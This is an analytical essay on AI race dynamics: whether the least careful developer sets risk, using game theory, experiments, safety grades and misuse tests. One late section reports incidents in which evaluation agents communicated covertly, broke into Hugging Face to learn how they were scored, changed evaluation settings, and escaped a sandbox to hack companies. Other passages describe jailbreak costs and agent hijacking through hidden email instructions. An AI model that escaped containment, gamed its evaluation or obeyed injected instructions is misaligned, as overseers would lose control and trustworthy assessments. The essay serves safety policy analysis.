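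A player with tighter restrictions than its loosest rival can loosen them to the rival's level at no extra risk, since the rival already determines the danger. So in equilibrium, every player's restrictions are as loose as the loosest player's. Whether a given level is stable depends only on the player who values winning most, because that player is the first to be tempted to loosen further. Since only the weakest link matters, four cautious players and one reckless one end up just as reckless as five players with the reckless one's priorities.

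Adding players makes the group more careful, provided that the most reckless player values the prize no more than it fears the catastrophe. When players start with equal strength, one that relaxes its precautions slightly raises its chance of winning in proportion to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. That value is 0.25 with two players, 0.16 with five and 0.09 with ten. The main downside for the player is a higher chance of dying, which doesn't depend on how many others would die too. As N grows, the benefit of relaxing therefore shrinks faster than the downside.

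Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite because, in their model, only the winner's shortcuts can cause a disaster. A team in a large field probably won't win, so it probably won't suffer from its own shortcut. In Polborn's model, a shortcut can kill everyone no matter who wins, so the team that takes it always faces the full risk.

That one assumption is enough to reverse the result. Let π be the value of the prize to the player who wants it most, and let the danger rise in a straight line as players remove restrictions. Polborn's condition then gives a catastrophe probability of T/(1 + T) in the best equilibrium, where

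T = απ(N − 1)/[N²(1 + π/N)].

If only the winner's choice can cause the catastrophe and everything else stays the same, the same calculation gives

T = απ(N − 1)/[N(1 + π)].

With α = 1 and a prize worth half of what a catastrophe costs, the probabilities are:

| Developers | Any developer's shortcut can cause the catastrophe | Only the winner's shortcut can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.1% | 14.3% |
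| 3 | 8.7% | 18.2% |
| 5 | 6.8% | 21.1% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 23.1% |

Loss of control could fit either column. The right-hand column fits better if the first system to cross some threshold determines the outcome, and the left-hand one if several companies run powerful systems at once and any of them could escape. The left-hand fit is imperfect, though, because Polborn's hidden limit is the same for everyone. Ten developers at the same level are either all below it or all past it, so a newcomer at that level adds no separate chance of failure. Anyone who uses Polborn's result to defend having many frontier developers therefore has to give up much of the independence that the diversity argument needs.

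The benefit of having more developers is also easy to lose. It assumes that the newcomers are no more reckless than the existing players. If one of five developers values the prize twice as much as in the table, the risk in the left-hand column is 11.8%, more than with the original two. If the contest strongly favours the strongest player (a high α), everybody removes all restrictions even when the prize is small. Everybody removing all restrictions is also always an equilibrium, because once a rival has done so, a cautious player loses its chance of winning and protects nobody. Following Hirshleifer, Polborn expects players to settle on the best available equilibrium, but rival companies in different countries may not manage that.

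Competition can make firms careful for more ordinary reasons. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studies harms such as toxic output and misinformation in a market where several firms build products on one company's language model. Competition generally leads those firms to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The company that supplies the model may still spend too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of making the model safer. Customers can respond to an unsafe product by switching to another firm's, but they couldn't respond to a global catastrophe that way.

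Firms may also wait to see what happens to a rival that deploys first. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that this can leave too few firms willing to enter a market. They also find that first-mover advantages can push firms to deploy too early, and that this is more likely when their technologies are similar. Waiting to learn from a rival's mistake doesn't help if the mistake kills everyone.

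### Restraint between two rivals

The players in these games mostly choose once, whereas AI companies can speed up or slow down every month and react to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause (0) to full speed (1). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while safety knowledge is enough to handle the more capable system. Once that system gets ahead, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk doesn't fall as the gap grows.

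A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β as its rival's capability grows. The firms can race forever or keep pace with safety, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. They summarize the danger of racing as the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as unattractive as it actually is. The outcome depends on its value.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. Even if both were keeping pace with safety, either would gain by breaking away.
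- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so each firm's best choice depends on what it expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium, but both firms always racing is not. A leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which one firm has a small lead and the effective hazard is 0.9. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so this hazard is in the middle range. If the leader slows down and its rival answers by pacing, both end up permanently safe. If the rival never stops racing, a temporary slowdown gives the leader 0.3396 per unit of its current profit, while racing straight away gives it 0.3448. Racing is then the better reply, but only by about 1.5%.

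Greater danger makes restraint easier here, which is the opposite of Tan's conclusion. When the leader pauses, it reduces the danger to itself at once, because the danger depends on the most capable system. Faster safety research also helps, since a firm that limits its growth to the pace of that research gives up less. Firms don't need to care about anyone else for this to hold, but restraint would be easier still if they counted harm to the public as well as their own lost profits.

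Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Companies use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a version in which each firm sees its rival's progress only after a lag L. A firm that secretly races can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. If the danger is low, no equilibrium keeps the firms in step with safety. If it is high enough, they can stay in step despite any lag. At levels in between, they can do so only if the lag is short. With the parameters above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk whenever capability is ahead of safety, cutting the risk from 0.9 to 0.6 makes the longest lag that still allows pacing about seven times shorter. So to stay in step, firms that think the danger is moderate need to see each other's work much sooner than firms that think it is high.

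Armstrong and his co-authors found that information about rivals usually increases the danger, which seems to contradict this. But the teams in their model commit to a safety level and cannot respond to one another, so learning that a rival is close only gives a team a reason to be less careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond, and sprinting is unattractive because each firm knows that a rival would notice and join in.

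The model has only two firms, and they agree about the danger. A larger group would presumably find restraint harder, since each firm would have to watch more rivals. It might also include a firm that thinks the hazard is below the lower cutoff and so has no reason to hold back, which is the kind of developer the weakest-link argument is about.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan estimates the losses from racing by modelling a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the future profits of all of them, but arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial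 prize.

Slowing down helps because safety knowledge builds up over time. In the main scenario, a year of safety research at the usual level cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. If safety knowledge did not grow, delay would only expose the world to dangerous systems for longer, so the laboratories would not choose to slow down and a common rule would not require it.

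| Who sets the pace | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories, with speed not affecting who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three laboratories under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

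The common rule sets the same research share for every laboratory, at the level that maximizes their combined expected value. Racing laboratories go much faster because each ignores the harm its speed does to the others and hopes to take the prize from them. Gan compares the two cases by the cut in cumulative hazard that would persuade a laboratory to accept one more month of delay. That cut is 8.3 percentage points when three laboratories race and 0.25 points under a common rule. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 points of the difference.

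In this table, the industry's total danger at a given pace is the same however many laboratories there are, so the rise from 53% to 75% to 81% comes entirely from laboratories racing harder. Under the same assumptions, a single laboratory with no outside rival would bear the whole hazard, so it would choose the same pace as the common rule.

Gan's other version, in which each laboratory adds its own fixed amount of danger, works more like Polborn's model. In the table's version, a laboratory's contribution to the total danger shrinks as others join, so it loses less by speeding up. That doesn't happen when the contribution is fixed. With the main scenario's prize, the competitive incentive to speed up is then strongest with three laboratories and weakens as more join. Each laboratory may slow down as others join, but in Gan's calculations not by enough to stop the total risk from rising.

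One careful laboratory can slow the others a little. If one laboratory in Gan's model adopts on its own the research share that a common rule would set, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is just over a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors likewise find that a credible commitment by one firm can slow its competitors. The least careful developers do not determine all of the risk in either model, but they keep most of it in place in Gan's.

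Gan's most surprising result is that laboratories would choose the 69-month pace without any rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. None could get ahead, so the prize would no longer reward speed. Each laboratory's research would also speed up every other laboratory, so each would weigh the full hazard its own work created. Alexander argued in 2015 that openness destroys the careful team's lead. Both can be right, because Gan's result holds only if every laboratory publishes all its capability findings immediately. If the careful laboratories publish and a careless one does not, the careless one gets their work and a private lead as well. Gan notes that real releases come late, leave some research out and reach foreign rivals.

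The figures are illustrative. The 75% and the 18 months are based on a worked example that reflects the judgment of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest so that the model produces that share. The model therefore can't be evidence that laboratories race this hard. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. If that chance is below about 12%, or the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, the assumed 50% share isn't an equilibrium at any contest strength.

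Capability research also nearly stops at the common-rule pace. When Gan caps the rule's delay to arrival at 12 months, the chance of catastrophe is 47%, much lower than 75% but still far above 6%.

### People and language models in a simulated race

All these models assume that developers calculate their best move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Domingos and Han had people play a simple race game for money. Two players act as companies and choose "safe" or "unsafe" development in each round, without seeing the other's choice until both have moved. A safe move adds 1 to a company's progress and an unsafe move adds 1.5. After the fifth round and each later round, the race has a one in five chance of ending. The company with more progress wins a prize of 100.

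A player also earns more in each round by making an unsafe move, but each unsafe move adds to the risk it faces if it wins. A winner that made only unsafe moves has a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all its earnings, depending on the version of the game. For a winner that mixed safe and unsafe moves, the chance is proportionally lower. The loser keeps its smaller earnings however it played.

Those rules strongly reward a small shortcut. In a nine-round race at the highest risk level, two players who always choose safe split the prize and earn 59 each. If one makes a single unsafe move, that player wins outright and can expect to earn about 99, even after allowing for a 10% chance of losing everything. Near-equal competitors gain the most from a shortcut, much as in Armstrong's public-information race.

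People tended to copy what their opponent had done in the previous round, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The copying gives some support to Fudenberg and Koh's idea that restraint can be mutual, but it also means recklessness spreads. The effect of falling behind is worrying for a crowded frontier, because a race with five companies usually has four behind the leader.

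The experiment gives less support to equilibrium predictions. A model of which strategies would spread through a population predicted unsafe play 98% of the time at the medium risk level and 2% at the high one, but the planned comparison found no clear difference between the people who played at those two levels. Players' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a gambling task, also did not predict how often they played unsafe.

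*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave the same two-player game to seven language models and compared their first five rounds with the human data. People played unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Individual people varied widely, but most of the models stuck to a narrow range of strategies. Companies that all took advice from the same model might therefore behave more uniformly, whether safely or unsafely, than human executives would.

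The researchers also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using two of the models:

| Model | Unsafe moves, three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% | 87.0% | 84.0% |

Unsafe play peaked at four companies for both models, so it did not keep rising as the group grew. Pham and colleagues don't attribute this pattern to the number of companies alone, since a larger group also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions. They also ran no matching two-company version. Only a winner can lose its earnings, so the game leaves out shared catastrophe and can't be used to test Polborn's assumption against Armstrong's.

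It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail on a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Showing it the arithmetic for each option raised its unsafe play from 52% to 61%.

The instructions' description of the company's executive mattered much more than the number of companies. In races with three to five companies, when GPT-5.4-nano was leading, it played unsafe about 3% of the time with a cautious executive and 99% of the time with a risk-loving one.

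## Do the least careful developers set the standard in practice?

A careless developer may cause a catastrophe itself, and it may also lead its rivals to lower their standards. In 2025 and 2026, outsiders graded AI companies on safety and tested how easily people could misuse their models, while several companies published or revised rules on how they would respond to a careless rival. This evidence lets us compare the weakest-link argument with what developers do.

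### How far apart are the developers?

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains, and gave it to seven outside experts. The experts graded the companies against fixed standards and decided themselves how to weight each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain grades on the American grade-point scale, where a B is worth 3 and a D 1.

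| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Existential safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI (US) | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta (US) | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai (China) | D | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D− | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI (US) | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | D | F | 0.47 | F |
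| Mistral (Europe) | not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

The gap between first and last is wide, but the leaders' grades are poor too. No company scored above D+ in the existential safety domain, which covers plans and research for keeping extremely capable AI under control. The earlier example of four careful developers at 1% and a careless one at 20% may therefore understate the risk from the careful ones.

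The index's grades don't measure the probability of catastrophe, so they can't show how much more dangerous the worst company is than the best. They also reflect how open a company is as well as how careful it is. The institute relied mostly on public information, and it could not verify companies' claims or judge how well they protect their models from theft. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey, and answering is one of the indicators. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. The index also leaves out Moonshot, which by October had the best open-weight model.

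### Attackers can pick the weakest safeguards

Direct tests of safeguards against misuse show even larger differences. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the Berkeley research non-profit FAR.AI, compares four American models by how much an attacker using FAR.AI's automated tools would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak". FAR.AI defines this as a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biological or cyber attacks.

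In FAR.AI's tests, $58 was enough to get harmful information from xAI's Grok 4.5 in every field tested, and $24 was enough for cyber attacks alone. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with the same method would cost more than $14,000. These figures are for an attacker who puts in little effort, and an expert could probably find many more jailbreaks.

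Google DeepMind ranks third of nine on the index, but its model's result was much closer to xAI's than to Anthropic's. This casts some doubt on using the index to identify careful companies.

Attackers can try one model after another, as FAR.AI points out, so the lowest price of getting help from any of these four matters most. If xAI alone fixed its model, that price would rise only to Google's level. It wouldn't change if Google alone improved, or if Anthropic and OpenAI doubled their spending on safeguards.

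That reasoning wrongly treats the models as equally useful to an attacker. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because anyone running one can remove its safeguards. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has compared several Chinese open-weight models with American models. In September 2025, it found that DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack than the best American ones. An attacker hijacks an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) by hiding instructions in something like an email so that the agent follows them.

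CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was more favourable. No publicly available hijacking attack worked on GLM-5.2, so Chinese and open-weight models are not always weakly protected. The model also refused most openly malicious cyber requests. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved developing software exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did.

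The comparison is slightly uneven because CAISI tested the American models with the filters that public users face, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers rather than through Z.ai's service. This still seems the right test for misuse, since attackers can also run the model themselves.

GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June 2026, and it matched the overall ability of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber work.

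However, Kimi K3 was much less capable than the leading models. It completed an entire simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result shows only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found a similar pattern across a much larger group, 52 models from ten developers. Experts wrote 398 biology questions that models should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 harmless ones that they should answer. Models refused anywhere from under 10% to almost 100% of the dangerous questions, and the best open-weight model refused less than half. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind closed ones in ability, and concludes that the best safeguards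 offer little practical security while capable, permissive open models are freely available.

That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the least careful developers determine only what an attacker can get from models a few months behind the frontier. Careful developers still control access to the newest abilities. That delay makes little difference if older models can already help someone cause a catastrophe. If only the newest models can, the delay gives defenders the time to prepare that Alexander described.

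### Standards that depend on rivals

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which abilities count as dangerous and what protections a model with those abilities needs. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it won't deploy very capable models until it has built safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

When OpenAI announced that version, it also described an exception. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. Before doing so, it would:

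- confirm that the risks had really changed;
- announce the adjustment publicly;
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework objected to this clause. The clause lets the company relax its standards when another developer is careless, which makes the weakest-link problem part of its written policy.

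How much it permits depends on the condition about overall risk. OpenAI could often meet that condition for misuse, because weaker safeguards at OpenAI add little danger if attackers can already get the same help from an unprotected rival. Krueger criticizes this marginal reasoning because every company can use it at once. The condition should be almost impossible to meet for loss of control, because a rival's poorly contained system doesn't make OpenAI's own system less likely to escape.

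The requirement to remain more protective than the rival is also weak. If every company had this clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least protective developer, and all of them could do so again if a newcomer had no safeguards.

There is little sign that this has happened to safeguards against misuse. Fifteen months after OpenAI announced the clause, GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack that FAR.AI tried, even though anyone could use Grok 4.5, with its $58 safeguards. Over three months, SecureBio also saw Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous questions rise by almost 30%, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused less often and Claude Opus 4.8 barely changed. If the weakest developer were setting the standard, the stronger developers' safeguards should all have been getting weaker.

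Promises to stop development have held up less well. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approach agreed danger points. Some cite what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

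Anthropic's change attracted the most attention, because the company had built its reputation on caution. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, with the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The institute's reviewers want Anthropic to reverse that decision and Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding" on pauses. They also say it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

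Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. Only the first reason depends on rivals. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Outsiders would find that promise hard to enforce, because it depends on what the company believes rather than on a test result others can check.

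Anthropic and OpenAI now say the industry should be able to slow down or stop temporarily, and the head of Google DeepMind has also supported a pause. But the Future of Life Institute notes that every such call depends on several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping together on the same verifiable terms. No company has committed to going first. Under those conditions, any major developer that refuses can keep all the others from stopping, so the least willing one determines whether the industry slows down, even if its rivals' safeguards remain strong.

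In comments published with the index, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the grading panel, says companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. OpenAI's clause doesn't go that far, since it rules out changes that meaningfully raise the overall risk, though OpenAI itself would decide whether a change does so.

Companies sometimes slow down without waiting for their rivals to agree. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It was strengthening its safeguards and preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework at the time, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An accident with its own agents had prompted the change.

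### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also raise standards. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a careful company publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, attracts talented people with its responsible practices, and shares risk analyses that help the public oversee the industry. Rivals then copy the practices to avoid losing staff and customers. He stresses that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

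Amodei's main evidence comes from recruiting. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates since its founding, and many joined because of a particular practice. Amodei asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He writes that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

This is plausible, but the evidence is weak and comes from someone with an obvious stake in the conclusion. The essay's account of recruiting includes no example of a practice that spread this way or a company that adopted one, and a company can become interested in a practice without spending money on it.

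A better example may be embedded evaluators, outside testers who get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to them voluntarily, and a White House accord later encouraged similar steps across the industry. Even in this case, the government may have done more than the market to push other developers in that direction.

Every weakness FAR.AI found belonged to a known type of attack, and other frontier developers were already using defences against it. A company could therefore catch up by copying those defences, without a scientific breakthrough. Yet two of the four models could still be broken for less than $300, after the leading developers had spent more than a year building up their defences. Public knowledge of better defences was evidently not enough to get every developer to use them.

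The index offers another rough test, since a race to the top should raise the lowest grades towards the highest, and a race to the bottom should pull the highest down towards the lowest. Neither happened between December 2025 and July 2026. Among the eight companies in both editions, the highest grade stayed at C+ while the lowest fell from D− to F. Meta improved, four companies got worse, and three stayed the same. The institute added two indicators and a reviewer between editions, so small changes may mean little.

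Five companies published fuller safety frameworks during this period, as American and European legal deadlines approached. The timing suggests that regulation was at least part of the reason.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July 2026 by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone as AI begins to automate AI research. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing that work. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a personal comment that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally.

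Amodei also signed it, alongside the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so it can't simply count as a rebuttal of his view. The two positions are compatible if competition affects different kinds of caution differently. A company can copy a rival's filter or whistleblowing policy with modest effort and may win recruits by doing so, but if it slows down for six months, it loses the lead that attracts recruits and customers. The race to the top should therefore work best for visible practices that are easy to adopt, and worst for slowing development.

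Amodei says a company can do more to raise other developers' standards if it is ahead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has given up revenue and some of its lead to stay true to its mission.

The signers of a November 2026 statement disagree. The Next Web reported that the statement, organized by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because the company warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's dropping of its pause commitment in February. They counted more than 1,000 signers within a week, including safety researchers and supporters of faster AI development.

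The index ranks Anthropic first, and the statement isn't evidence that Anthropic is more careless than its rivals. The disagreement is about what to compare Anthropic with. Amodei claims that total risk is lower with a company run this way than without it. Checking this would require knowing how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic, which neither recruiting stories nor safety grades can show.

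### When the leader is the weak link

So far the weakest developers have been those with the loosest safeguards on released models, but the most serious known accident of 2026 happened at one of the leading developers. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. OpenAI reported that a few agents had also run commands on its research computers and changed evaluation settings. It called the break-in a "warning shot".

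In *AISN #79*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) recall that Anthropic's agents had also reached the internet from a supposedly secure internal environment and hacked into companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were the two highest-graded companies in the index. Its reviewers had just ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, based on evidence up to early June. They had also advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before deploying models widely inside the company.

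Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) quotes him saying both were "gambling with our lives".

A company can be careful in one part of its work and careless in another. In the same month as the break-in, FAR.AI's results placed OpenAI's safeguards among the best. Those safeguards control what customers can get from a released model, but they do little to contain agents that a company is testing internally before release.

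Releasing models carelessly mostly creates a risk of misuse. Developers that trail the frontier seem to be the most careless, although Google's result is an exception. Outsiders can measure this carelessness fairly well because they can buy access to a model or download it.

Carelessness in internal use, including testing, mostly creates a risk of loss of control. The leaders are more exposed to this risk because they have the strongest models first and use them before release. Outsiders usually learn about a failure only if the company discloses it or the agents damage somebody else's systems. Less open companies may therefore have had accidents that outsiders haven't heard about, so the known incidents can't show that OpenAI and Anthropic contain their agents less well than xAI or DeepSeek do.

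Careless training, such as rewarding a model for the wrong behaviour or failing to notice what it learns, is even harder to compare between developers. A model trained this way may cause trouble inside the company as well as after release. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. This suggests that the lagging developers have a training problem as well as weak filters, but behaviour in tests is only indirect evidence of how a company trained its model.

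How much a laggard's carelessness matters for loss of control also depends on how far behind it is. Suppose that AI becomes able to cause a catastrophe at some level of ability, that the leader reaches that level first, and that a laggard gets there L months later. If each then has a constant monthly hazard, the laggard adds more hazard than the leader over the first H months only if its monthly hazard is more than

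H/(H − L)

times the leader's. With a six-month lag, the laggard must be more than four times as dangerous per month to add more hazard over the first eight months, but only twice as dangerous over a year. With a one-month lag, being 15% more dangerous is enough over eight months. For the first L months, the laggard adds nothing, and all the danger comes from the leader, however careful it is by comparison.

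This calculation assumes that the laggard learns nothing from the leader's accidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI tightened isolation, network access and permissions on its research systems. A company several months behind could make the same changes before its own models could carry out a similar attack. It would need to know what had gone wrong at OpenAI and be willing to devote time and computing power to preventing it.

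## Can defenders with comparable AI limit the harm from one careless release?

Attackers can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, so careful developers can't prevent misuse by themselves. Whether one careless release leads to catastrophe then depends on defenders, many of whom have AI at least as good as the attackers'.

A single model can support many attacks. If k groups each attempt a catastrophe, and defenders independently stop each attempt with probability c, the chance that at least one succeeds is

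1 − cᵏ.

If defenders stop 99% of attacks, there is still a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed. To keep that chance below 5%, they would have to stop about 99.95% of them. Defenders can tolerate many more failures when each attack does limited damage, as with ordinary break-ins at companies. Stopping 99% of those prevents about 99% of the damage, and people can recover from the rest.

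### When one success is enough

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives the best-known reason to fear attacks that need to succeed only once. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, much as Scher does with AI projects. Once drawn, a ball can't be put back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

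His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition:

- states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things;
- no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems;
- people's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

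He defines devastation as something at least as bad as losing 15% of the world's population, or losing more than half of world output for over a decade.

Bostrom compares two imaginary technologies, each of which takes five semi-skilled people a year of work to use. Most cities would probably survive the first, which produces one small nuclear bomb, but the second produces a biological agent that can kill billions after a single release and would probably destroy civilization within a few years.

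He also estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows in advance how many such people it would take to devastate civilization with a new technology, and the number could be one or many thousands. If every order of magnitude is equally likely, halving the number of such people helps only when the number needed lies between half the current total and all of it. That interval covers 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 10% of a range of three orders and 5% of a range of six. Halving the number of would-be attackers who can use a dangerous model should help equally little, so gradual improvements in safeguards should reduce this risk only slightly.

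Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis also allows for defence, because in his terms a vulnerability closes once people can affordably stop attacks from doing unacceptable damage. It therefore supports the weakest-link argument only for technologies against which such defence remains unavailable for a long time.

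Nick Bostrom's general remedy in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is far stronger policing and global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, which would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output. A government could use that system to stop many would-be mass murderers, but also to suppress its political opponents.

### What happens when both sides invest more

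*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings of "offence-defence balance", including relative spending, the extent of the damage and the difficulty of an attack. It concludes that shifting the balance towards defence is more useful than working out which side it favours.

In 2019, the AI governance researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked how the balance between offence and defence changes as both sides invest more. In their model of attacks on software, extra investment helps attackers when both sides invest little and helps defenders when both invest a lot. This doesn't hold for every technology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe's results varied widely between military scenarios, and that missiles probably favour offence.

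A small example shows why the advantage can change sides. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws, and a side that puts in effort x finds each flaw with probability 1 − e⁻ˣ. Defenders fix whatever they find. If attackers put in effort a and defenders d, attackers can expect to have

20(1 − e⁻ᵃ)e⁻ᵈ

usable flaws, meaning flaws that they found and the defenders missed.

| Attackers' effort | Defenders' effort | Usable flaws |
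|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 17.2 |

At first, more searching mostly gives attackers previously unknown flaws. Eventually defenders find nearly all the flaws, and further searching gains attackers very little. This is probably the best theoretical support for the diversity argument in software, because many developers selling strong models would increase searching by both attackers and defenders.

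The last row shows what happens when only the attackers use those models. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this objection to relying on Garfinkel and Dafoe's result, which matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. The example also overstates how well defenders would do, because it assumes every fix reaches every computer at once. On a machine whose owner never installs updates, the attackers can use every flaw they find.

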